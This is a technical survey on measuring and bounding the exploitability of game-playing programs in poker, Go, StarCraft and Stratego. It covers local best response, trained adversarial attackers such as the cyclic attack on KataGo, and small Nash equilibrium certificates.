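A program that searches during play may not have a fixed strategy, because its choice in a situation can depend on random numbers, how much time it had, or the results of earlier searches. A table of its moves can therefore be misleading, as in the guessing game where player 2's program always picks heads the first time.

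Šustr and colleagues use their alternative measure, the average result over a series of games, to define a formal guarantee. A program is $(k,\varepsilon)$-sound if, over any series of at least $k$ games and against any opponent, its expected average result is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy from an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. If the program's choices don't depend on earlier games, this condition reduces to ordinary exploitability. The program in the guessing game fails the condition over a single game, but its average result approaches the game value as the series gets longer.

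The definition also helps explain why a search can look correct in every situation and still be exploitable. In the guessing game, "heads in the first situation, tails in the second" is an equilibrium strategy for player 2, and so is the reverse. Suppose a program searches each situation separately and finds the first strategy in the first situation and the reverse in the second, so it picks heads both times. Each choice belongs to some equilibrium, but together they lose every game to an opponent who picks heads.

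Šustr and colleagues call this weak property local consistency. It is enough for a guarantee in games like chess, but not in games with hidden information. Online Outcome Sampling had only this property. DeepStack and Student of Games avoid the problem by passing the opponent's values from one search to the next, so that later searches continue the earlier solution. ReBeL avoids it by passing on the ranges from its randomly chosen iteration.

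### Exact tests in small games

Researchers have computed the exploitability of ReBeL and Student of Games in games small enough to allow it. These tests check whether the algorithms behave as the theorems predict, but they don't bound exploitability in larger games.

Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL on four small versions of Liar's Dice. Because ReBeL's strategy varies from run to run, they averaged its strategies over 1,024 playthroughs and measured the exploitability of the average, a method that tends to overstate exploitability slightly. With CFR as the search method, the results ranged from 0.015 to 0.024. In the version with one six-sided die per player, ReBeL's exploitability was 0.024, compared with 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game for the same number of iterations, so using learned values increased exploitability even in a tiny game.

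Brown and colleagues also tested ReBeL on a version of no-limit hold'em in which betting starts in the third round. ReBeL became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the full game. This was the largest test, in a game with roughly 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> information sets, but they measured exploitability for only one set of four shared cards, with fixed stacks and at most three bet sizes.

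Schmid and colleagues tested Student of Games in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map with two detectives and five rounds. They fixed a random seed, ran the search at every public state in order, and combined the results into one strategy. They repeated this with 50 seeds and reported the lowest, average and highest exploitability. Exploitability fell with more training and with more search, as the theorem predicts.

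For comparison, they measured methods that have no such guarantee. In Leduc, the best result from a common search method that samples possible hidden cards was 465 thousandths of a chip per hand. The best of three standard reinforcement learning methods reached 78, and the other two ended near 900 and 1,300. Always folding loses 1,000. The guarantees therefore seem to separate methods that approach an equilibrium from methods that may not, although the result of 78 shows that a method without a guarantee can still do fairly well.

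### Stratego, dark chess and alternatives to ranges

Even if the constants were small, these theorems would be hard to apply to games with more hidden information than poker. The networks take as input a probability for every hidden hand or arrangement a player could have. In hold'em there are at most 1,326 of these per player, but a Stratego player can arrange 40 pieces in about 10<sup>33</sup> ways. Brown and colleagues say that ReBeL's input would be intractably large for a chess variant with hidden pieces, and Schmid and colleagues describe the same limitation for Student of Games.

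The best programs for Stratego and dark chess both search during play, but these theorems don't bound the exploitability of either program. Match results also don't give a useful bound for Ataraxos, the Stratego program. The dark chess program's search omits some positions that a safety proof would have to cover.

A designer can avoid ranges by having each player, where the search stops, choose from a short list of strategies for the rest of the game. A table gives the payoff for each pair of choices, so the program needs to predict a limited number of payoffs instead of values for infinitely many combinations of ranges. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) uses this method, and Pluribus used a similar one. The search would lose nothing if the lists contained every possible strategy, but with short lists the solution protects only against the continuations on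 the opponent's list, and a real opponent may have a better one. Solving an abstraction that leaves out some of the opponent's options has the same problem.

Proving a bound on a poker network's worst-case error would require much more than testing it on additional samples. ReBeL's network takes 2,652 hand probabilities as input, and trying only two settings for each would mean about 10<sup>798</sup> combinations. Each check would also require solving the rest of the game from that point to find the correct values. Moravčík and colleagues used more than 175 years of processor time to solve ten million situations for training one of DeepStack's networks, even though they allowed only two bet sizes. A proof would have to cover whole regions of inputs at once and bound the correct values there without solving each situation separately.

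## Hand-built counter-strategies against no-limit poker programs

Researchers can attack a program and see how much they win even when nobody can measure or usefully bound its exploitability. Lisý and Bowling's local best response (LBR), a simple counter-strategy, beat four competition programs by more than 3,000 mbb/g each. It needs the program's action probabilities but no training. LBR has since lost to several newer programs, and those losses are much harder to interpret than its wins.

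### How local best response works

LBR plays ordinary hands against the program and tracks the program's range, which is the probability that it holds each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. At the start, all hands that don't contain LBR's own cards are equally likely. Each time the program acts, LBR updates the range by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hand's probability by how often the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the program always raises with a pair of aces and raises one time in ten with a seven and a two, a raise multiplies the odds of the aces over the seven and two by ten. The range is exact because LBR reads the frequencies from the program itself.

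To choose an action, LBR looks one step ahead and assumes that both players will check or call from then on. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount LBR must add to call, and $w$ its chance of winning at a showdown against the current range. For a bet of $a$ chips on top of the call, let $f$ be the probability that the program folds, and $w'$ LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Folding is worth zero, and the other options are worth

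$$U(\text{call}) = wP-(1-w)c,$$

$$U(\text{bet } a) = fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

LBR takes the option with the highest value.

In the three-card game, suppose LBR is player A and holds the jack, while the program is player B and calls only with the king. The pot holds two chips. B has the queen or the king with equal probability and folds the queen, so a one-chip bet is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. Checking is worth nothing because the jack always loses, so LBR bluffs. This is the best response, and LBR finds it because no betting follows its decision. In hold'em, more betting usually follows, so the assumption about checking and calling is wrong.

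LBR's wrong assumption can't cause its winnings to exceed the program's exploitability on average. LBR uses only information available to a best response, so it is a legal counter-strategy, and its bad decisions only reduce its winnings. Lisý and Bowling played each deal from both seats to cancel the game value, so the lower end of the confidence interval is a lower bound on exploitability.

### What LBR won

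Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean, as well as Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. Each result comes from 50,000 deals played from both seats, with a margin of error between about 50 and 160 mbb/g.

| Options LBR could use | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
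| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| The program's own bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Each of the four programs was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g in its worst result, over four times what a player loses by always folding. By comparison, the margin in every match among the top three programs in 2016 was under 24 mbb/g. Even when LBR never bet, it won at least eight times the 50 mbb/g that a professional aims for.

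The winner of that competition, Baby Tartanian8, is missing from the table because its designers couldn't support the test before the deadline. To save disk space, it always took a single action where its solution mixed several, and Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

More options don't always help LBR. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won 619 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013, but it won 5,062 mbb/g when it had to check or call in the first two rounds. Play against a program that always calls shows why. The best response to that program waits for the last card, then goes all-in if it is more likely than not to win, and earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR earns only 34 because it goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, even if later cards could lower that chance. With betting delayed to the last two rounds, it earns 49.

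Such effects also make it risky to rank programs by these bounds. Slumbot looks 1,423 mbb/g more exploitable than Act1 when LBR can bet the pot or go all-in, but only 461 mbb/g more when LBR has 56 bet sizes.

### Cards or bets?

Lisý and Bowling limited LBR to bets in the program's abstraction to separate the losses caused by card abstraction from those caused by translation. These bets need no translation, and the programs had nearly reached equilibrium within their abstractions, so almost all of the loss must come from merging hands.

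By this test, most of the programs' losses came from merging hands. Allowing LBR 56 bet sizes instead of the program's own raised its winnings by 319 mbb/g against Hyperborean 2013 and didn't raise them against Hyperborean 2014. LBR's developers didn't know the exact bet sizes in Slumbot's and Act1's abstractions, but pot-sized and all-in bets are nearly always included. With only those two, LBR won more from Slumbot than it did with 56 sizes, and about four fifths as much from Act1. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* attributes the weakness of these programs to translation, which doesn't fit the figures for Hyperborean.

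A program with no card abstraction to exploit can still lose just as much through translation. Lisý and Bowling's program Full Cards distinguished every hand but included only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. Solving it took about 14 years of processor time and almost two terabytes of memory, even with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

Against Full Cards, LBR first used the same four actions and bet only in the last two rounds. It lost 536 ± 87 mbb/g. With 56 bet sizes in those rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g. With only seven actions (fold, call, the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in), it won 1,849 mbb/g.

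A program can lose chips when an opponent bets an amount missing from its set of bet sizes. Suppose the pot is 100 chips in the last round and the opponent bets 200. Calling a third of the time makes bluffs of this size break even. The corresponding frequency is one half for a bet of 100 and one in eleven for an all-in bet of 1,000. If the program rounds the bet down to 100, it calls half the time, and an opponent who bets 200 only with unbeatable hands wins an extra 100 chips on average instead of 67. If the program rounds up to 1,000, it folds ten times in eleven, and the opponent can bluff with any worthless hand for an average profit of (10 × 100 − 200)/11, or about 73 chips.

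Some programs choose at random between the two nearest bet sizes, with probabilities that depend on how close each is. Lisý and Bowling tried this with Full Cards, and LBR still won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g.

These results can't be used to assign each kind of abstraction a fixed share of a program's exploitability, because Full Cards has fewer bet sizes than a competition program would normally use, and every figure is only the amount that one greedy attacker won.

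### What a loss by LBR means

Full Cards is also the best evidence that a failed attack does not show a program is hard to exploit. When limited to the program's own four actions, a true best response wins 90 mbb/g, but LBR did 626 mbb/g worse than that and lost. It lost even though the program was exploitable for at least 2,300 mbb/g in the real game.

LBR can lose this badly because its formula leaves out later bets. Suppose it must call 100 chips to win a pot of 200, with a 40% chance of having the best hand at the end. The formula values the call at 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 chips. But if the opponent bets again in the next round and LBR folds some hands that would have won, it may win only a quarter of the time, and the call then loses 25 chips on average.

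Restricting LBR's actions can hide even an obvious weakness. Any bet would win the pot against a program that always folds, but LBR cannot bet when it is limited to folding and calling. It then wins only 250 mbb/g, because the program checks when it faces no bet.

A loss by LBR therefore gives no lower bound on exploitability above zero and no upper bound at all. The size of the loss is uninformative too. With pot-sized and all-in bets, LBR lost by more to Full Cards than it later did to DeepStack.

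### DeepStack

Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against DeepStack in four settings, and it lost in all of them. The results are in mbb/g:

| Options LBR could use | Act1 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
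| 56 bet sizes on the flop, then fold and call only | 847 ± 78 | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The last setting targets the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks. Moravčík and colleagues also changed the bets that DeepStack itself considered, and LBR lost between 383 and 479 mbb/g each time.

DeepStack does not translate bets, because it solves each situation with the real pot and stacks. For the opt-out payoffs in its gadget game, it uses the opponent's values from just before the bet, much as Libratus does. It computes those values with only a few bet sizes, so a bet size it left out might be worth more to the opponent than those values. LBR tried 56 sizes and found no profitable way to use them, at least with one step of lookahead.

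The comparison is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws that made the older programs lose thousands, but it doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is low in absolute terms. Moravčík and colleagues wrote that "these experiments do not prove that DeepStack is flawless", and that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search. Their main table is easier to misread because it lists 0 for DeepStack beside 3,302 for Act1 and explains only in a note that LBR found no positive bound.

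### Newer programs

LBR has since failed against other programs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, trained a poker program by reinforcement learning in three days on a single server. It beat Slumbot by 111 mbb/g, and LBR lost to it by more than 335 mbb/g over 40,000 hands. They repeat the DeepStack paper's caution but then say the result demonstrates low-exploitability play, which doesn't follow.

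*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* reports a local best response (LBR) value of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 mbb/g for a program trained by self-play. If that number is LBR's winnings, as in the DeepStack paper, LBR lost much more to this program than to DeepStack. The program is hardly stronger than Slumbot, against which it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g over 900,000 hands, so the size of LBR's loss would be a poor measure of a program's quality. If the minus sign instead marks a loss by the program, its exploitability is at least 1,460 mbb/g, about twice what it would lose by always folding.

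Stronger attackers could look further ahead or learn by playing against the program. *OpenHoldem* proposes training such an attacker by reinforcement learning, but reports only the LBR result in the exploitability analysis of its own program.

The idea has also spread beyond poker. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles, in which both players choose their moves at the same time. At every decision, the attacker sees the program's move probabilities and picks the best reply. One version, which used a standard tree search, was competitive against fixed opponents but lost to this attacker however it chose its moves. On a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1, a best reply gained 0.117 per decision when the program always took its most likely action, but only 0.0004 when it randomized using its full mixture. However, the attacker calculates these gains with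 the program's own payoff estimates, so the 0.0004 figure doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

### Language models

Recent tests of language models at no-limit hold'em are matches, with no attempt to find a best response. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that had beaten Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 ± 30 mbb/g. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204, and GPT-4, a much older model, lost 1,362. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models advice written by expert players for the situation at hand, and GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 ± 25 to 57 ± 21.

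Each loss gives a lower bound on the model's exploitability, probably a very loose one. GTO Wizard AI approximates an equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it profits from outright mistakes but not directly from reasonable actions taken in the wrong proportions. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised an opening raise only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. Provost and colleagues consider the models "likely highly exploitable" for such reasons, but didn't measure how exploitable they are.

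These bounds may be very loose. The program that always calls lost 2,411 mbb/g to GTO Wizard AI, but a best response would win about 50,000 mbb/g against it, so its loss in the match was less than a twentieth of its exploitability.

Expert advice could reduce a model's losses in matches and still leave it predictable. *PokerSkill* uses 46 thresholds for bet sizes, and its code is public. Nobody appears to have tried it, but an opponent could look for bets just above or below a threshold that make the model fold or call too often, much as LBR exploits translation.

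In a very small game, researchers can also bound a language model's weakness from above. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses matching pennies with unequal prizes. Two players each choose one of two sides, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent has only two replies to each prompt, so enough samples of the model's choices can be used to evaluate both. When models had no randomizer, an opponent fitted to half of their answers gained between 16% and 56% over its equilibrium payoff on the other half. With a randomizer, the fitted opponent lost 1.5% against Claude Haiku 5.5, but the 95% bounds on the gain of an opponent who knew that model's exact probabilities still ran from 0 to 14.3%.

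## Trained attackers in Go, StarCraft and Stratego

Local best response uses a formula that makes sense only in poker. In other games, researchers usually train a new program solely to beat the target. The new program's average winnings minus the game value are a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

### Learning a best response

Training an attacker is simpler than training a strong player because the target's strategy doesn't change. In the three-card game, an attacker facing a target that calls only with the king can learn to bluff with the jack by trying both actions many times. It doesn't need to know the target's rule, because the target's replies follow fixed probabilities, just as the cards do. This makes the game a single-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can work on.

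Timbers and colleagues built a general attacker this way, called approximate best response (ABR). At each turn, ABR samples the hidden information, such as the target's cards, from the exact probabilities implied by the target's strategy and the target's moves so far. It then searches ahead, using the target's strategy to predict the target's moves and a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. The network trains on the search results and on who won.

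They checked ABR in games where the exact answer is known. One target, A2C, came from a standard reinforcement learning method that isn't designed for hidden information. The figures are winnings added over both seats, in big blinds for hold'em:

| Game | Target | Best response wins | ABR wins | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | Random play | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc hold'em | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
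| Liar's Dice | Random play | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Limit hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Limit hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
| Limit hold'em | Random play | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

ABR is much better at finding weaknesses than an ordinary strong opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy won only 30% of the available winnings against the A2C player. But ABR missed almost a third of the available winnings against a player who always calls, one of the simplest possible targets.

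ABR also takes a lot of computation. An exact best response in Leduc takes 30 microseconds to compute, while ABR takes 150 seconds. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. In Go, they attacked their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing itself. ABR learned to beat the copy however far it searched, but took much longer to find the weakness when the copy searched more.

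The weakness was in the scoring at the end of the game. Before counting, Go players normally remove stones that are bound to be captured, but most computer versions count whatever is on the board. ABR steered the game towards positions where this changed who won, and the AlphaZero copy predicted a win for itself right up to the end.

### The attacks on KataGo

This could have been specific to one laboratory's copy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move. The attackers had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

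Their attacker started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new player would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the attacker first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions with more search.

The first attack again exploited the scoring rules, by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Once a simple rule kept KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

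Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. A player captures a group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it evaluates the ring as safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until about a move before the attacker captures the ring.

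This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours so that the game value cancels, the result at 4,096 visits puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.92 or more after allowing for sampling error. This lower bound is close to the maximum possible value of 1. At ten million visits, 50 games support a lower bound of only about 0.15.

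### What years of play had missed

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness. KataGo's training against itself hadn't removed the weaknesses.

The cyclic attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, so testing KataGo against ever stronger conventional opponents would not have led to it. Those opponents all fell far short of a best response to KataGo, and its record against them gave no indication of how far.

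Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the attacking program's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of such matches. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the attack against several more Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

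### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether KataGo could be repaired.

KataGo's developers had already added a defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but attackers trained against the newer networks won again, mostly with different rings of stones. One used an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives up two stones to recapture one, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture.

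For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the attacker, retrained the attacker against the new KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already trained against. The final version still lost to newly trained attackers.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why the program misevaluates large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program to roughly the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness.

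In the table, the attacker always has 600 visits per move, and its training compute includes that of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Target | Target's visits per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of target's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (two-stone trick) | 512 | 6% | 91% |
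| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The attack in the last row appears to need a lot of compute relative to its target because the transformer program had little training and the attacker's total includes training inherited from an earlier attacker. The attacker's additional training took fewer GPU-days than the transformer program's training.

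A win rate below 50% gives no lower bound above zero, since a copy of the target would win half its games. The attacker's 42% against the nine-round version with 65,536 visits therefore does not formally prove that version exploitable, although a player that loses to amateurs could win so often only by exploiting blunders. At 4,096 visits, the best lower bound for that version comes from an ordinary opponent, the undefended KataGo of 2022. It won 66% of games, compared with the attacker's 59%, which also suggests that the defence had weakened the defended version somewhat.

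The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported in 2026 that the new design gave significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks. Tseng and colleagues' result makes it unsafe to assume that the change of design fixed the problem. But their transformer had far less training than the new networks, so the result doesn't show that those networks share the weakness.

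### AlphaStar's exploiters

An attacker that starts from random play is unlikely to succeed in StarCraft, where a strategy can take thousands of actions to produce a benefit. DeepMind's AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft and uses them badly, it does worse than before, so training does not reinforce the attempt.

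DeepMind therefore started its agents from imitation of human games and made attackers part of the training. As *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes, AlphaStar's training pool, called the league, had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents played against themselves and everyone else in the league. They became the final program.
- Main exploiters played only against current and earlier main agents, to find weaknesses in them.
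- League exploiters played against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members shared.

When an exploiter won often enough or reached a time limit, a copy joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that main exploiters were reset each time. The main agents were never reset, but restarting the main exploiters from the imitation agent let them look for a different weakness.

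AlphaStar's designers rated agents by their results against other agents. They also compared the strength of whole pools of agents, using the value of a game in which each side picks an agent from its own pool. Both measures depend on which agents have been trained. Garisto (2019) reported that Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

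A simplified StarCraft with four strategies illustrates the problem. A rush beats an economic strategy, the economic strategy outgrows a defensive one, and the defensive strategy survives the rush. The fourth strategy, a surprise air attack, is missing from the pool. Each entry is the row strategy's payoff against the column strategy.

| | Rush | Economy | Defence | Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
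| **Economy** | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Defence** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Air** | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a program picks rush, economy and defence a third of the time each. Every strategy in the pool averages zero against it, so its exploitability within the pool is zero. The air attack wins an average of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 per game, which is the program's true exploitability. If the air attack also beat defence, the true exploitability would be 1, but the exploitability within the pool would still be zero.

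Exploitability within a pool is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability in the full game, as is the result of any search that covers only some of the counter-strategies. Adding a strategy to the pool may also change which mixture is best. With the air attack included, the only equilibrium plays economy, defence and air with equal probability and never rushes.

### Stratego

The published results for DeepNash and Ataraxos in full Stratego are scores against people and older programs. They don't include an exploitability figure, and nobody appears to have published a trained attack on either program.

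Both teams that attacked KataGo suggest DeepNash's training method as a possible defence. The method aims to approach an equilibrium, whereas ordinary self-play rewards a program for beating its current self. Nobody will know whether this would protect a program for a game as large as Stratego until somebody attacks one.

ABR can't be used against a Stratego agent in its present form because it requires the exact probability of every hidden situation, and Stratego has far too many of them. An attacker could do without these probabilities and learn only from playing, as attackers do in smaller games, but it would then have much less help from search in finding a weakness.

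### When an attack fails

An attacker that loses to its target has not found a best response, because a copy of the target would break even if it played both seats equally often. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains programs for games with hidden information, therefore flags an attacker as a failed search if it scores worse than the target does against itself. For each target it trains ten attackers and reports the best score. The highest of ten noisy scores tends to slightly overstate the chosen attacker's true strength, so a strict lower bound on exploitability requires replaying that attacker in fresh games.

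An attacker can pass this check and still be far from a best response. In the Liar's Poker experiments of *Beyond Reasoning*, attackers won about 1.0 units per round from an early version of the program Solly and about 0.25 from later versions. Solly may have become four times harder to exploit, or its remaining weaknesses may have been too subtle for the attackers, which were networks with three layers of 64 units.

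Lack of compute is one reason attacks fail. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft program trained in a league like AlphaStar's. With the compute available, training each generation of exploiters for as long as DeepMind had would have taken more than ten days. When the training was shortened, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened over time. Someone who looked only at the exploiters' results would have concluded that the main agent was becoming very hard to exploit.

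An attacker with enough compute may still fail because it explores badly. In chess, ABR beat Timbers and colleagues' copy of AlphaZero when the copy had trained for 50,000 steps, but not when it had trained for 100,000 or more. They think ABR never won a game against the longer-trained copy and so had nothing to learn from. The target was not strong, since its network alone couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, and with search it couldn't beat any level above the fifth. An off-the-shelf chess program would probably have given a better lower bound on exploitability.

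The nine-round version of KataGo is an even clearer case, because one attack failed and another succeeded when it played with 4,096 visits. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained from an early checkpoint levelled off at a 4% win rate after 1,401 GPU-days, while the attacker from the arms race won 59% of its games. Without the second result, the first would have looked like evidence that the defence worked.

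Attackers also need access to the program they are attacking. The cyclic attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept predicting their moves as if they were KataGo. Human players later showed that both programs had the same weakness as KataGo.

### Effort as a measure of its own

Timbers and colleagues argue that an attacker's effort is worth reporting even though a failed attack proves little, because the difficulty of finding a weakness is worth knowing in itself. In chess or Go, a program with one losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns, whether that line takes an hour or a century to find. The effort needed to find the line distinguishes between such programs, and it matters to anyone whose opponents have limited budgets.

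Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness at a chosen win rate as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins that often, without using more search per move than the program does. The compute needed depends on the attacker's access to the program, since someone who can copy its weights can win half the games with no training.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort needed to exploit a program. For undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, the cyclic attack shows that 2,223 GPU-days are enough to win 97% of games, though fewer may be enough. Tseng and colleagues note that in general they can only bound this kind of robustness from above, because they can't try every training method. To claim that a program is hard to exploit, a designer needs a lower bound on the effort, which requires a statement about all possible attacks, just as an upper bound on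 exploitability does.

Effort could support a numerical upper bound if someone proved how close an attacker must get to a best response. Suppose a theorem established that, against any program of a certain kind, an attacker with training budget $T$ falls short of a best response by at most $\eta(T)$, with 95% probability. If the attacker then won $w$ per game, averaged over the seats, we could conclude with 95% confidence that

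$$e \le w + \eta(T),$$

plus a margin for the error in measuring $w$. ABR's record of finding 69% to 100% of the available winnings can't take the place of such a theorem, because those were different targets, and the same method found nothing against the later versions of the chess program.

The theorem also couldn't cover every Go program. One exception is the earlier example of a program that plays perfectly except that it resigns after one particular sequence of thirty moves. The attacker chooses fifteen of those moves, each from roughly 200 legal ones, which makes about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> combinations, and it learns nothing about the right choice from a wrong one. An attacker that learns only from playing would have to try a large share of these combinations, so $\eta(T)$ would stay near its maximum for any realistic budget.

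A useful theorem would have to assume that the program has no isolated weaknesses like this, and someone would have to prove that the assumption holds for the actual network. One way would be to show that if the program handles a position correctly, it also handles similar ones. KataGo lacks this property. Tseng and colleagues found that versions trained to resist one kind of ring still lost to others, even though the differences were subtle to human players and made the rings no harder to defend against.

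## Certificates that cover only part of the game

A proof of an upper bound on exploitability must account for every counter-strategy, but it doesn't require examining every position. If the rules limit what the opponent can win in some part of the tree, we can assume that the opponent wins the maximum there and leave that part unexplored. This is a relaxation, like letting B see A's card in the three-card game, except that it gives the opponent better payoffs instead of more information.

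*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) turns this idea into a general method for games with hidden information.

### Optimistic payoffs

A trunk is a game tree with some branches cut off. Each cut has a lower and an upper bound on the payoffs that could occur beyond it. A certificate consists of a trunk and a strategy for each player.

Checking a certificate takes two best-response calculations inside the trunk. Let $\bar b_1(s_2)$ be the most that player 1 can win against $s_2$ if every cut branch pays player 1 as much as its bounds allow. Let $\bar b_2(s_1)$ be the same for player 2 against $s_1$. Then

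$$e_1(s_1)+e_2(s_2) = b_2(s_1)+b_1(s_2) \;\le\; \bar b_2(s_1)+\bar b_1(s_2) = \varepsilon.$$

The inequality holds because any counter-strategy from the full game can make the same choices inside the trunk, and it earns at least as much at the cuts as it would in the full game. The bound holds whatever the two certified strategies do beyond the cuts. The game value cancels as before, and the check takes time proportional to the size of the trunk.

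### A small example

Suppose that before the deal in the three-card game, player A can choose to play a much larger game instead. Nobody has explored the larger game, but under its rules A can't win more than 0.10 chips or lose more than 2. The trunk is the three-card game plus one cut branch.

Suppose both players use their equilibrium strategies for the three-card game, and A never chooses the larger game. B's best response then yields −1/18, because B cannot enter the larger game. A's best response to B could win 1/18 in the three-card game or at most 0.10 in the larger game. So ε = 0.10 − 1/18, or about 0.044.

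If A chose the larger game one time in ten, B's optimistic winnings would rise to 0.9 × (−1/18) + 0.1 × 2 = 0.15, and ε would be 0.25. Good certificates therefore use strategies that avoid the cuts.

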